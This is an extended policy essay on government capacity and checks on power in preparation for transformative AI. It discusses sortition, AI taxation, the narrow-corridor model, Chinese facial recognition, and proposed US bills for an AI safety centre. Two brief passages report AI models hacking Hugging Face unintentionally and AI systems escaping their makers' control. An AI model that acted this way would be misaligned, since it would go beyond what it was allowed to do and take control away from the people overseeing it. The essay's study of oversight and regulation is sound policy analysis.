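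One of Carvalho's proposals is to choose some legislators by lot, as ancient Athens chose members of its councils and many countries still choose jurors. The usual objection is that randomly chosen people lack expertise. Carvalho replies that AI will make human expertise less important in government, while protecting the public against a narrow elite will become more important. Selection by lot also makes it harder for that elite to decide who gets into parliament. Because it changes whose interests the legislature represents but gives parliament no more power over an executive that ignores it, it is a better answer to lobbying than to a coup.

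### Taxing or owning AI income

Taxing AI companies and sharing the proceeds would support people financially but could weaken them politically, which Kulveit and colleagues call a shifted burden. A government has a reason to listen to people who pay taxes. If people live on government payments instead, the government can control them by threatening to stop the money, so they depend more on the state behaving well.

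The leverage the state gains would depend on who controls the payments. Norway's oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. A country with a similar fund built from AI profits could pay each person $9,000 a year from a 3% return. Ministers who set the payment each year could use it to reward supporters and punish critics. They would have less leverage if each citizen owned a share of the fund outright, because they would first have to take the share away, and a court might stop them. That safeguard would last only as long as courts could still protect property.

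Many countries might not have much AI income to share. Carvalho expects governments outside the United States to struggle to tax American AI companies, which could shift their profits to tax havens. Carvalho urges other democracies to develop AI systems that they own and control, and wants competition authorities to return to an older purpose of antitrust law, which is to prevent private economic power from threatening democracy.

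Drago and Laine prefer to distribute AI itself widely. They agree that good institutions matter more than ever, but think that institutional solutions alone "won't be stable" because incentives would keep working against them. They want tools that make people more productive instead of replacing them, and later AI systems that answer to individual users. The productivity tools would preserve people's bargaining power only while a person with AI does better work than AI alone. After that, people would have to rely on owning AI, which again requires someone to enforce their rights.

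### Rules on government AI

Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and limiting what AI may do without it. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more useful AI becomes, the more a country gives up by restricting it and the stronger the temptation to evade the rules. If only some countries keep the restrictions, the most powerful economies might be the ones whose people have the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

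*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that people lose the ability to judge important decisions if they never practise. Sahoo would therefore permanently accept some inefficiency by requiring people to deliberate over some decisions even when AI is faster. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity to govern falls beyond recovery after 15 to 20 years without safeguards and after 25 to 35 years with standard ones, such as procedures for contesting AI decisions. These times follow from the simulation's assumptions, so they are very weak evidence about how quickly real governments would decline.

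A temporary safeguard can still be worth having. If the greatest danger of a coup lasts for three years, a rule that holds for ten would cover it and leave several more years to find something better. A limited lifespan is therefore less of a drawback for anyone who expects transformative AI soon, provided the safeguard can be in place in time.

The reasoning of Kulveit and colleagues also suggests that such a rule would last longer if governments gave up less by following it, because they would be under less pressure to evade it. A law that kept people in every clerical job would be expensive and would soon have powerful opponents. It would be far cheaper to reserve a few hundred posts for people with secure jobs and the authority to refuse, such as those who approve arrests, release weapons, certify election results or change the instructions of government AI. They would need enough time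 to examine each decision, which an official who had to approve 500 arrests a day would not have.

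## Whether a more capable state is a better one

Officials' power to refuse an order matters only because the state can carry out the orders they approve. A government that gets better at finding tax evaders usually gets better at finding dissidents too, but people on both sides of the argument about short timelines mostly assume that the ability to carry out orders is worth having.

### Power over society and power through it

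Hanson and Sigman's capacity index covers only infrastructural power, the ability to carry out decisions throughout the country. Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, distinguished this from despotic power, the freedom to act without negotiating with groups outside the state. A Chinese emperor could in principle do anything to anyone, but had trouble reaching subjects who lived far away. A modern democratic government can tax wages at source and enforce a decision almost anywhere within a day, but people would call it a coup if the government killed its opponents.

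| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| Low despotic power | Feudal: medieval European kingdoms | Bureaucratic: today's capitalist democracies |
| High despotic power | Imperial: ancient Egypt and Rome | Authoritarian: Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union |

Mann finds that infrastructural power has grown over the long run, while despotic power has risen and fallen with no overall trend. On that reading, growing capacity has not reliably made states freer or more tyrannical.

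A state that can enforce more rules tends to make more of them, and Mann thinks this makes despotic power over individuals and marginal groups more likely, even in a democracy. Democracies have much more power over such people than over dominant groups. According to *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025), American tax audits fit this pattern. The IRS uses software to open audits of people who claim a tax credit for low earners, because their returns are simple enough for a computer to check by fixed rules. These audits fall disproportionately on Black single mothers. The harm comes partly from too little state capacity, since the software can't handle rich people's more complicated returns. Bullock and colleagues expect better AI to handle those too, which would make enforcement fairer.

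Methods of control also spread beyond their inventors. Writing began with temple accountants in Mesopotamia and then helped despots run empires. Once alphabets made it easier to learn, traders, village priests and small city-states adopted it, and their power came to rival that of the empires. States have borrowed methods too. The Soviet Union used accounting and surveillance methods much like those capitalist companies had pioneered. AI could likewise strengthen either the state or the people outside it. But writing took well over a thousand years to spread, and a government that gets powerful AI first might need only a short lead.

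### The narrow corridor

Acemoglu and Robinson argue in their 2019 book *The Narrow Corridor* that liberty needs a state and a society of roughly equal strength. Communities without a state limit violence through restrictive customs, which the book calls a "cage of norms", as MIT News explains. A state that is too strong crushes opposition. In the corridor between these extremes, the state and society each have to keep growing to match the other, which the book calls the "Red Queen effect", after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place.

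Acemoglu and Robinson (2022), in *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?*, turn the idea into a formal model. An elite invests in state capacity, and everyone else invests in the ability to organise. Both investments make the country more productive, but each side can also use its strength in a contest over who sets policy. Getting started is expensive, because a tax service, for example, has to train, pay and supervise collectors across the country before it works well. Adding capacity after that is cheaper. Small differences at the start can therefore lead to a weak state, a despotic one, or an "inclusive" one in which both sides are strong.

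The inclusive state ends up with the most capacity, because an elite that already dominates has less reason to keep investing. Mann noticed something similar about the Second World War, when Britain mobilised its society more fully than Nazi Germany or the Soviet Union did. If this is right, reformers don't have to choose between capacity and checks in the long run.

In the model, the same boost to the state can also help one country and harm another. Suppose a country stays in the corridor as long as neither side is more than 1.5 times as strong as the other, and AI adds 4 points to the state's strength. A country whose state strength is 3 and whose society's strength is 6 enters the corridor at 7 and 6. A country that starts at 7 and 6 moves to 11 and 6 and leaves the corridor on the despotic side. If AI also added 2 points to society's strength, the second country would stay in the corridor.

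Acemoglu and Robinson's historical support is thin, because they chose Prussia, Switzerland and Montenegro to illustrate the model's three outcomes. Singapore fits the model poorly, since it combines very high capacity with weak democratic checks. One city-state doesn't refute the model, but the claim that balanced states become the most capable is less secure than the simpler point that the effect of extra capacity depends on where a country starts.

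### Two ways AGI could upset the balance

Bullock and colleagues apply the corridor to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. They see two ways out of the corridor. A government could use AGI to watch and control everyone, becoming a "despotic Leviathan" (Leviathan was Thomas Hobbes's name for the state). Or private actors could outgrow the government, leaving an "absent Leviathan" that can no longer govern them. Either could happen through changes to officials' individual decisions, the structure of government agencies and the democratic process.

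Enforcement decisions in individual cases change when monitoring becomes easy. Drivers often roll through stop signs at empty junctions. This is illegal, but police usually ignore it unless it is dangerous. When Tesla's self-driving software did the same, the US road safety regulator could see every instance, and Tesla had to recall the software in 2022. Few people would accept such strict enforcement against human drivers. Bullock and colleagues think automatic enforcement might have the benefit of forcing legislators to fix laws that work only because officials don't fully apply them.

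Agencies made up of many offices, each using its own judgement, could become what scholars call "system-level" bureaucracies, where software makes most decisions and few or no officials deal with the public. A single AGI system could run copies of itself for every task. Unless somebody deliberately gives other people a way to instruct the system or object, control will pass to the few who set its goals. This shift in control could happen legally and gradually, without an AI-enabled coup.

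**Democratic input** could change if people let "digital twins", AI models of their own preferences, comment on policies or vote on their behalf. Officials would learn far more about what the public wants than they can from an election every few years. But whoever chose the training data or the questions could distort the answers. Elected representatives might also come to seem unnecessary, although they do more than report opinions and can, for example, refuse to pass a budget.

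An absent Leviathan could emerge if companies, criminals and ordinary people adopt AGI faster than the government does. They could use it to create false identities and financial structures too complicated for investigators to follow. Even if nobody meant to hide anything, billions of AI agents could generate more activity than regulators could examine. This is plausible because US agencies have adopted AI slowly and unevenly.

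A country could also leave the corridor in both directions at once, because agencies adopt AI at different speeds. Its police might have excellent facial recognition while its financial regulator still relied on old software. The government would then watch citizens closely and large companies hardly at all, which is an extreme form of the imbalance Mann described.

### Are the remedies specific enough?

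Bullock and colleagues recommend privacy technology, AI whose reasoning people can inspect, human oversight, more public participation and better planning for the future ("anticipatory governance"). To act on a recommendation, a legislator has to know who must do what and how to check that they have done it. Most of these recommendations don't include that information. For anticipatory governance, for example, the authors suggest methods such as scenario planning but don't specify an agency, budget or deadline.

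A few proposals are more concrete. In a shorter version for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, Bullock proposes that an algorithm's recommendation should have to come with an explanation for an official, who must formally approve any high-stakes outcome. A parliament could pass that as a law, but it would still have to define "high-stakes", give officials enough time to think, and protect those who say no.

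Privacy technology is also fairly specific. Bullock and colleagues cite work on "structured transparency", which lets one organisation learn a particular fact from another's records without receiving the rest. A housing office could confirm that a family's income was below a limit without seeing the family's tax return. Engineers could build this for two particular agencies and test whether it leaked anything else.

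They also praise Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that adds corrections to posts. A note scores higher if people from different political sides find it useful, and anyone can inspect the algorithm. It is a real example of automated decisions that no single faction controls, though X's owner could switch the feature off.

The remedies for an absent Leviathan are vaguer. Bullock and colleagues suggest updating regulation and competition law for private use of AGI, and perhaps restricting access to its most dangerous uses, but they don't say which uses or who should decide.

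Even the concrete proposals mostly depend on a government agreeing to restrain itself. A government already close to despotism has the least reason to agree, so a legislature or court would need to impose the safeguards while it still had the power to.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The most direct evidence that AI can strengthen an autocracy is the research on Chinese facial recognition that Carvalho cites. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, collected 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news coverage. They compared when and where these events occurred with a record of nearly 3 million government purchasing contracts. About 28,000 of these contracts were between public security agencies, such as police forces, and companies that make facial-recognition AI.

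They first tested whether unrest leads the police to buy more of it. When unrest in a prefecture (a district below a province) rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Something else, such as economic growth, might have increased both, so they made a second estimate using only the differences in unrest predictable from local weather combined with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. The estimated effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38.

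Testing whether the purchases worked was harder, because police buy most where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues looked at weather that usually makes unrest more likely, and asked whether it had less effect where the police already had more AI:

unrest = β₁(AI stock) + β₂(weather) + β₃(weather × AI stock) + controls

They estimated β₂ at 0.92 and β₃ at −0.23, so an AI stock one standard deviation above average reduced the effect of the weather on unrest by about a quarter. The same increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras reduced it by at least half, while cameras alone did not effectively suppress unrest.

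AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect on unrest. This makes it less likely that police AI is linked to less unrest just because well-run prefectures buy more technology and have calmer residents. The result for police AI is significant only at the 10% level in the basic version and at the 5% level in some others. News reports may also miss unrest that the government censors, though the results were similar for protests, demands and threats.

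A year after buying AI, police forces were hiring fewer people, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs. The study did not examine whether officers refused orders, but a force with fewer patrol officers has fewer people who could refuse them.

Repression also helped the AI industry. Two years after receiving its first police contract from a prefecture with high recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49%, including some for commercial customers. It was also about three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues conclude that autocracy and AI innovation can strengthen each other, but they don't claim that AI is the main reason China's government is stable.

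These results provide little evidence about democracies, and none that buying AI turns a democracy into an autocracy. Every prefecture had the same ruling party, so the data cannot show what happens when a court can block a police contract, newspapers can report it and voters can remove the people who signed it. The technology would presumably identify protesters just as well in a democracy, so any difference in outcome would have to come from limits on its use. In Buenos Aires, a court exposed the misuse of facial recognition, but only after officials had searched for thousands of people who were not fugitives.

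### Better decisions for whom?

Even a government that answers to its citizens can use extra competence badly. For example, a fisheries ministry might learn to predict exactly where fish will be. Its country's fleet would catch more, which would please voters, but a stock shared with two other countries would collapse sooner, and fishermen in those countries could not vote the government out.

People who try to improve institutional decision-making concede this problem. They warn that better methods can produce decisions that benefit an institution and harm the wider world, and they advise estimating that risk before helping. A simple version of the estimate is

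change in value = gain in effectiveness × (benefit to those it serves − harm to others)

If a ministry's work benefits its own side by 10 and harms others by 4, making it 20% more effective adds 1.2 to the net benefit. If it harms others by 15, the same improvement subtracts 1.

Reformers can try to widen the range of people whose interests an institution considers, or they can help it pursue its existing aims more effectively. Forecasting training helps with existing aims. Institutions are probably easier to persuade to adopt this kind of reform, because staff soon find out whether a decision was good for their organisation, while its effects on outsiders can take years to appear. An institution's official aims are a poor guide to its actual ones. If a ministry's leaders mostly want to stay in power, better forecasts will help them do that.

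Stronger courts and elections help when leaders' aims differ from their citizens'. They do much less for foreigners and future generations, who may need treaties or constitutional limits instead. This matters for AI because a government that becomes better at anticipating its rivals could use that skill to negotiate a safety agreement or to race ahead of them.

### One data system under two governments

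If a country linked its tax, benefit, health, address and vehicle records and let AI search them all at once, many administrators would welcome it, since AI works badly with scattered and inconsistent data. How the system affects citizens would depend on who can restrain the executive.

| Part of the system | If courts and parliament can restrain the executive | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Linked income and benefit records | Finds families who qualify for help but have not claimed it | Stops payments to critics and their relatives |
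| Linked addresses and vehicles | Sends warnings and emergency money after a flood | Finds the people who drove to a protest |
| AI that looks for unusual payments | Detects fraud, including by ministers | Starts tax investigations of opposition donors |
| Log of every search | Lets an auditor see who misused the data | Shows the ruler which officials are investigating the ruler |

The log is supposed to be a safeguard, but it protects citizens only if somebody independent reads it and can act on it.

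The choice also depends on the probability, p, that the executive escapes control. Suppose the linked system produces 1 unit of benefit a year under a restrained executive and 5 units of harm a year under an unrestrained one. Its expected annual value is then (1 − p) − 5p, which is positive if p is below about 17%.

Now suppose the agencies keep their files separate and answer only specific questions from one another, as structured transparency allows. This is less convenient, so the benefit falls to 0.8, but the harm falls to 2. The expected value is 0.8(1 − p) − 2p, which is positive if p is below about 29%. With these invented numbers, full linking is best only if p is below about 6%. Separate files are best between 6% and 29%, and above that the country should build neither.

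An unrestrained executive could later order the agencies to merge their files. AI makes merging them easier because it is good at matching names and addresses across inconsistent records. Separation would last longer if independent bodies controlled access to each set of files, because a merger would then require their cooperation or a visible change in the law.

### When checks should come first

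Whether a state can safely build capacity before strengthening checks on its power depends on how easily it could use that capacity against particular people. Forecasting floods or returning undeliverable letters gives a ruler little help against opponents, so there is no reason to delay building the capacity to do these things. Some kinds of capacity are themselves checks, such as skilled auditors, an election authority that can count votes quickly, and technical staff who work for parliament. The main concern is tools that identify, track or punish individuals. These should arrive together with new limits on their use if courts still bind the executive, and only after those limits are working if the executive already ignores the courts.

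Starting work on a tool and its safeguard at the same time isn't enough, because the safeguard can take much longer. Chinese police bought more facial recognition within three months of an outbreak of unrest, while making courts independent can take decades. The two take effect together only if the tool stays switched off until the safeguard works. If transformative AI is close, that favours safeguards that a country can set up within a year or two, such as requiring a warrant from an existing court before anyone searches across several databases.

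Some political scientists, including Samuel Huntington and Francis Fukuyama, have argued that strong states come first and democracy later. South Korea and Taiwan roughly followed that order. Acemoglu and Robinson reject it as a general rule, because a state that becomes too strong can stop democracy from developing. AI is another reason for doubt, because a state that builds its capacity with AI may not need the workers and soldiers whose bargaining power helped bring democracy to earlier strong states.

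The strongest case against waiting is that weak states also fail to protect people. Mann argues that custom, bargaining and force cannot keep order among strangers for long without binding rules, and that a state can protect most people from powerful private groups. Acemoglu and Robinson add that a very weak state cannot support effective democratic institutions. Liberal Currents' *A Fraught and Narrow Corridor for Liberty*, a review of their 2019 book, describes how citizens who distrust the state give it less money and power, so it performs badly and confirms their doubts. Eventually the state may be unable to keep the public safe or settle disputes. This could happen quickly if criminals have advanced AI and the police don't.

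Keeping a state weak doesn't reliably restrain its ruler either. In 2025 the US government lost a large part of its workforce while Congress's ability to restrain the president fell sharply. Democracies that refuse to use AI could also lose ground to authoritarian states. One Forethought estimator expected those states to gain influence if transformative AI takes longer to arrive.

A country where the police don't come when people call should not have to wait for a model constitution before it gets basic policing and courts that can enforce a judgment. Georgia's replacement of its traffic police was probably worth doing even though its democracy later declined, because drivers no longer had to pay bribes at the roadside. A nationwide facial-recognition network would have been a much worse choice for the same country. Donors can apply this distinction within a single project. A development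 bank that pays for a tax office's AI could also pay for the auditor who inspects it, and withhold money for linking tax files to other records until the auditor has full access and has published a first report.

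## General government reform or bodies built for AI

A national government preparing for transformative AI could improve hiring, procurement and courts throughout the state, create a specialist body to test AI systems, pass laws that give officials information and powers for later use, or plan for emergencies. It could do some of each, but legislators and skilled staff have limited time, and if transformative AI arrives soon, whatever the government leaves until last may come too late.

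### What governments can invest in

Some people want to strengthen the government's general abilities first. The Federal News Network commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argues that any collective action on AI has to include rebuilding the government's expertise, starting now. Watney's claim that the same building blocks help with every problem supports this approach.

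AI companies have asked for specialist bodies instead. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a blueprint that one leading developer published in June 2026. The company wanted a stronger federal centre to evaluate the most advanced models and measure how far AI is improving itself. It also wanted a national resilience strategy for computing, biological defence and cybersecurity. The blueprint would have replaced state AI laws with a single federal one, so the company had something to gain from it.

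Other proposals would give officials powers to use only if needed. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems it considers capable of catastrophic harm. Its sponsors cited an incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, an AI startup, without anyone intending it. A milder bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would only direct the federal centre to track how well AI systems can develop their successors, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

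Emergency plans include Jackson's proposals for running power grids without AI and for practising shutdowns. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, also suggest a "reserve corps" of private-sector experts whom the government could call on in a crisis. (This is Charlie Bullock, not the Bullock who wrote about AGI and the narrow corridor.)

| Investment | Rough time to effect | What it depends on | Who advocates it |
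|---|---|---|---|
| Reform of hiring, procurement and courts | A year or two for one rule, decades for independent courts | Support from many ministries and several governments in a row | Watney; Federal News Network's commentary |
| Specialist AI body | Months to open, probably a few years to become good | Money, freedom to hire, access to companies' models | Winter and Bullock; some AI companies |
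| Information and powers held ready | Immediate to 18 months after a law passes | A legislature that passes the law and staff who can use it | Winter and Bullock for information; members of Congress for both |
| Emergency plans | Months to write, longer to rehearse | Clear authority and people who can respond | Jackson; Winter and Bullock |

The time needed to establish legal powers starts only once a law passes, and passing one can take years. Winter and Bullock note that Congress enacted just 27 laws in 2023. AI bills have also moved slowly so far. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

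### Radical Optionality

Winter and Bullock offer the fullest case for building specialist capacity early. Their strategy, "radical optionality", is to avoid heavy regulation for now while preparing the government to regulate competently if that becomes necessary. They make four assumptions:

1. Transformative AI could plausibly arrive within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what risks it will bring or how best to manage them.
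3. Governments will have to oversee it eventually, because a technology this powerful will have military uses.
4. Building the capacity for that oversight takes years.

If these are right, a government that waits for unmistakable danger will have too little time to recruit experts, set up secure testing and agree on how to share sensitive information. It may then regulate in a panic. But if it writes detailed rules now, it will probably get them wrong.

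In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that covered only AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the underlying system. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, but the law would still not have covered a model of the kind it was meant to regulate, and changing the threshold would have required another bill. Winter and Bullock would let a regulator define which models are covered, since an agency can update a definition faster than a legislature can.

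Most of their recommendations are ways to gather information. Companies would report test results and security measures to the government and publish what they safely can, and auditors would check whether companies followed their own safety plans. Employees could warn a federal office about serious dangers without losing their jobs, even if nobody had broken the law. The government would test models itself, help companies protect them from theft, and hire more experts than it currently needs.

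These measures require little of companies. Under a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed, about five companies would each have had to email the government once every few months. The rule would have been quick to set up, but it was also easy to abandon because it depended on an executive order. The government dropped it after President Trump revoked that order.

The strategy is "radical" because Winter and Bullock would have governments spend almost without limit on it. They argue that a measure with a 95% chance of being wasted would still justify its cost a thousand times over, because the remaining 5% concerns the most important invention in history. For a measure costing $1 billion, that means

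0.05 × benefit = $1 trillion

so the benefit, if it came, would have to be $20 trillion. AI's total effect could easily be larger than that. But a hiring scheme or a reporting rule would influence only part of the total, and they don't estimate how much.

The calculation also doesn't help much in choosing between investments, because a 5% chance of improving the transition to transformative AI would justify court reform as readily as a testing centre. Even a government with an unlimited budget would have to decide where to put the people who know how to test advanced AI, since money can't quickly increase their number.

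### Unused and misused powers

A government can learn that a technology is dangerous and still not act. In September 2026, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, President Trump asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact (Associated Press, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). The administration has not said how it will check whether companies comply.

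That month a coalition including Consumer Reports and Common Cause wrote to the Senate in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signatories welcomed the companies' voluntary openness but said it would keep falling short without binding federal standards. They wanted the government to set those standards and require independent audits.

Winter and Bullock could accept much of this. They wrote in April, before that summer's incidents, and agree that preparation will stop being enough if AI starts to pose dire risks to public safety. The dispute is over whether that point has come. Winter and Bullock concede that people may disagree about when AI has become dangerous enough to regulate, but they don't say what evidence should settle the question, so an official who doesn't want to regulate can always call for more preparation.

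A government might also use its new abilities too readily, acting on problems that its regulators only imagine. Winter and Bullock discuss this risk and reply that reporting rules and testing are hard to abuse, and that elected politicians can supervise the agencies. Their reply has become weaker in the United States, where Congress's ability to restrain the president fell sharply in 2025.

They take the danger seriously enough to leave wider emergency powers out of their recommendations, partly because of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. In their view, the government appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish an American company for its position in a contract negotiation. Yet a government might need to take the same steps, such as cutting off a supplier or forcing changes to a model, if the model really were dangerous.

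A government that hasn't specially prepared for AI can still take drastic action. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) writes that the US government caused two of the most capable American models to go offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. Rasser wants the government to have intermediate options. This proposal supports the case for expertise, because officials need to understand a danger fairly well before they can restrict one use of a model and leave the rest alone.

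"If-then" rules, which Winter and Bullock also recommend, could reduce both risks. A legislature might decide in advance that if a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, its developer must meet a strict security standard before releasing it. Officials could not then either ignore a model that met the condition or use the rule against a company they merely disliked. But the rule would still depend on a body that tests models competently and reports the results honestly.

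### How quickly Britain and the United States built testing bodies

Britain and the United States both set up a body for AI quickly. Britain announced a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. The Biden administration announced its own AI Safety Institute the same month. Each government could put its institute inside an existing department, so neither waited for a new law.

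Leading AI companies soon agreed voluntarily to share details of their models with the American institute. Winter and Bullock note that the United States and Britain have tested some models together before release, and that Britain shares results from its own tests. All this took far less time than reforming a civil service does.

Winter and Bullock call the British institute world-leading and estimate that it gets about ten times as much money as its American counterpart. ABC News puts the American budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British one, which implies roughly $80 million for Britain. The United States spends far less on testing AI even though most of the leading AI companies are there.

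In Britain, both the Sunak and Starmer governments also treated hiring researchers from leading AI companies as a key measure of the institute's performance. The institute therefore kept its support when Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024. It became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, a sign that ministers could change its emphasis, but it did not run short of money.

The British case shows that a determined government can build a strong AI body without first reforming the rest of the state. It is weaker evidence about whether the institute could survive a hostile government, because the institute has not yet faced one.

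The European Union has more legal authority but a harder time recruiting. Under its AI Act, companies have to document how they manage serious risks, and the European AI Office can obtain some of those documents. Winter and Bullock report that slow hiring procedures and pressure to represent every member state's nationality proportionally make it harder to staff the office. The office can update many details of the rules but not some of the Act's basic definitions. For instance, it is often unclear whether a modified model counts as a new one that has to meet all the requirements again.

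### How the American centre lost its independence

The Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Dropping "safety" from the name suggested a change of priorities, although the centre was still responsible for assessing the safety of new AI systems.

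Leadership changes probably did more damage. In April 2026 the centre's director lost the job within days of starting, and the next one resigned after a few months. Since then the head of the centre's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has also served as acting director.

The centre also stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August Congress began asking why. Governments have good reasons to keep some results secret, such as instructions for breaking into a power grid, but without any published findings, outsiders can't tell whether the centre has found a danger, whether anyone has acted on it or whether its work is still good.

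In November, ABC News carried an Associated Press report that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The claim came from two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that AI companies dislike. Others think closer contact with the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, because an adviser the president listens to can have more influence than an independent one but has less freedom to publish bad news.

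None of this required Congress to change the law. The same arrangement let the government open the centre, and a later administration redirect it, within months. A clear legal basis would help, but it might not be enough. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a draft bill that would establish the centre in law, with a director appointed by the Secretary of Commerce. Because the president chooses the secretary, the president would still have a great deal of influence over the director.

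Stronger protection might include a fixed term for the director, limits on dismissal and a duty to publish results except for specified security reasons. The centre could also be required to send its full findings to Congress and the White House at the same time. This would make it much harder for a single office to suppress a warning, although the president could still ignore one.

In June the House science committee voted unanimously to advance a bill that would establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the centre's current budget. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to authorise $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need. He also withdrew an amendment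 to remove a limit on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

### What the bills of late 2026 would require

Members of Congress now have much more ambitious plans for the centre. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none had passed as of 4 December 2026.

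| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan, Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, Democrat | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, Republican |
| Stage | Revised bill | New bill | Discussion draft |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Main control | Evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Binding safety standards and possible limits on the pace of progress |

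The FRONTIER Act has already changed once. The July version defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). It also required developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years to publish a safety framework, register and undergo an independent audit each year, as *Congress moves at tech pace* explains. Thresholds written into law could become outdated, like SB 1047's, if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power.

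Schiff's office announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A law could at least specify what companies have to show and let them challenge a refusal.

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released an outline on 19 November and, according to Targeted News Service, a draft text on 2 December. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) proposes penalties for violations and emergency powers against models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Companies would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

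The draft would let the centre limit how fast a company's AI capabilities can grow and require a certain amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The centre, which no longer publishes test results, would then have some control over the speed of AI progress.

Doing this properly would take many more experts. Suppose the centre put ten evaluators inside each of five companies, at $400,000 a year each including equipment and overheads. That would cost

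5 × 10 × $400,000 = $20 million

which is the entire yearly amount in the House science committee's bill. There would be nothing left for writing standards, investigating incidents or defending decisions in court. The staffing and cost figures are invented, but a centre with $10 million a year clearly could not do all the work in the draft.

Under the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts, independent organisations would do some of this work instead of the centre. These evaluators could keep working if a president weakened the centre, and charities can help fund them. But someone has to check that they are competent and not too close to the companies they examine. Winter and Bullock note that even leading proposals for private regulation rely on a capable government office to license and supervise the private regulators. That office would be smaller than one that tested every model itself, but it would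 need many of the same skills.

### The 18-month delay

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. If it became law in March 2027, those measures would begin in September 2028. The AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive during 2027. On Greenblatt's slower estimates, about 85% of the important decisions about AI would remain to be made at the end of 2028.

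The delay isn't necessarily a mistake. Lawmakers could order the centre to start evaluating every leading model within 60 days, but it would probably do the job badly with its present staff. Andrews and colleagues warn about this problem, which they call premature load bearing. The IRS adapted to a new tax law within months, but it was a huge agency with long experience of collecting taxes.

Congress could safely shorten the delay by strengthening the centre before passing the larger law. If the centre hired 50 evaluators in early 2027 and they practised through voluntary agreements, they might be ready for mandatory testing within a few months of the law passing. This is probably the best argument for Winter and Bullock's strategy, even for someone who wants strict regulation as soon as possible, because preparing now could bring the rules into force earlier.

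The Commerce Secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately, while most of the system for evaluating models would come 18 months later. Until then, the secretary would have the strongest power in the bill and relatively little information about when to use it. Winter and Bullock would first build the capacity to gather information, and they are wary of new emergency powers. The sponsors can reasonably answer that a dangerous model might appear before the evaluators do. A compromise would be to let early emergency orders expire after a few weeks unless a court or an independent panel of experts agreed to extend them.

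Winter and Bullock also argued in April that their approach was more politically realistic than sweeping restrictions, such as an international ban on developing frontier AI or a moratorium on building data centres, which they said had no realistic chance in the near future. Eight months later, the SAFE AI Act had a Republican sponsor. The Act is milder than either of those proposals but goes well beyond preparation. One Republican is far from a majority, but the sponsorship shows that political feasibility can change faster than a government can train staff.

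### Whether specialist bodies can do without general reform

Specialist bodies have an advantage when time is short. Britain opened one in seven months, and expert hiring ranked above slower reforms in the timing calculations under every set of weights. The best counterargument is that such a body is still part of a government, so it is subject to that government's rules on hiring, money and dismissal.

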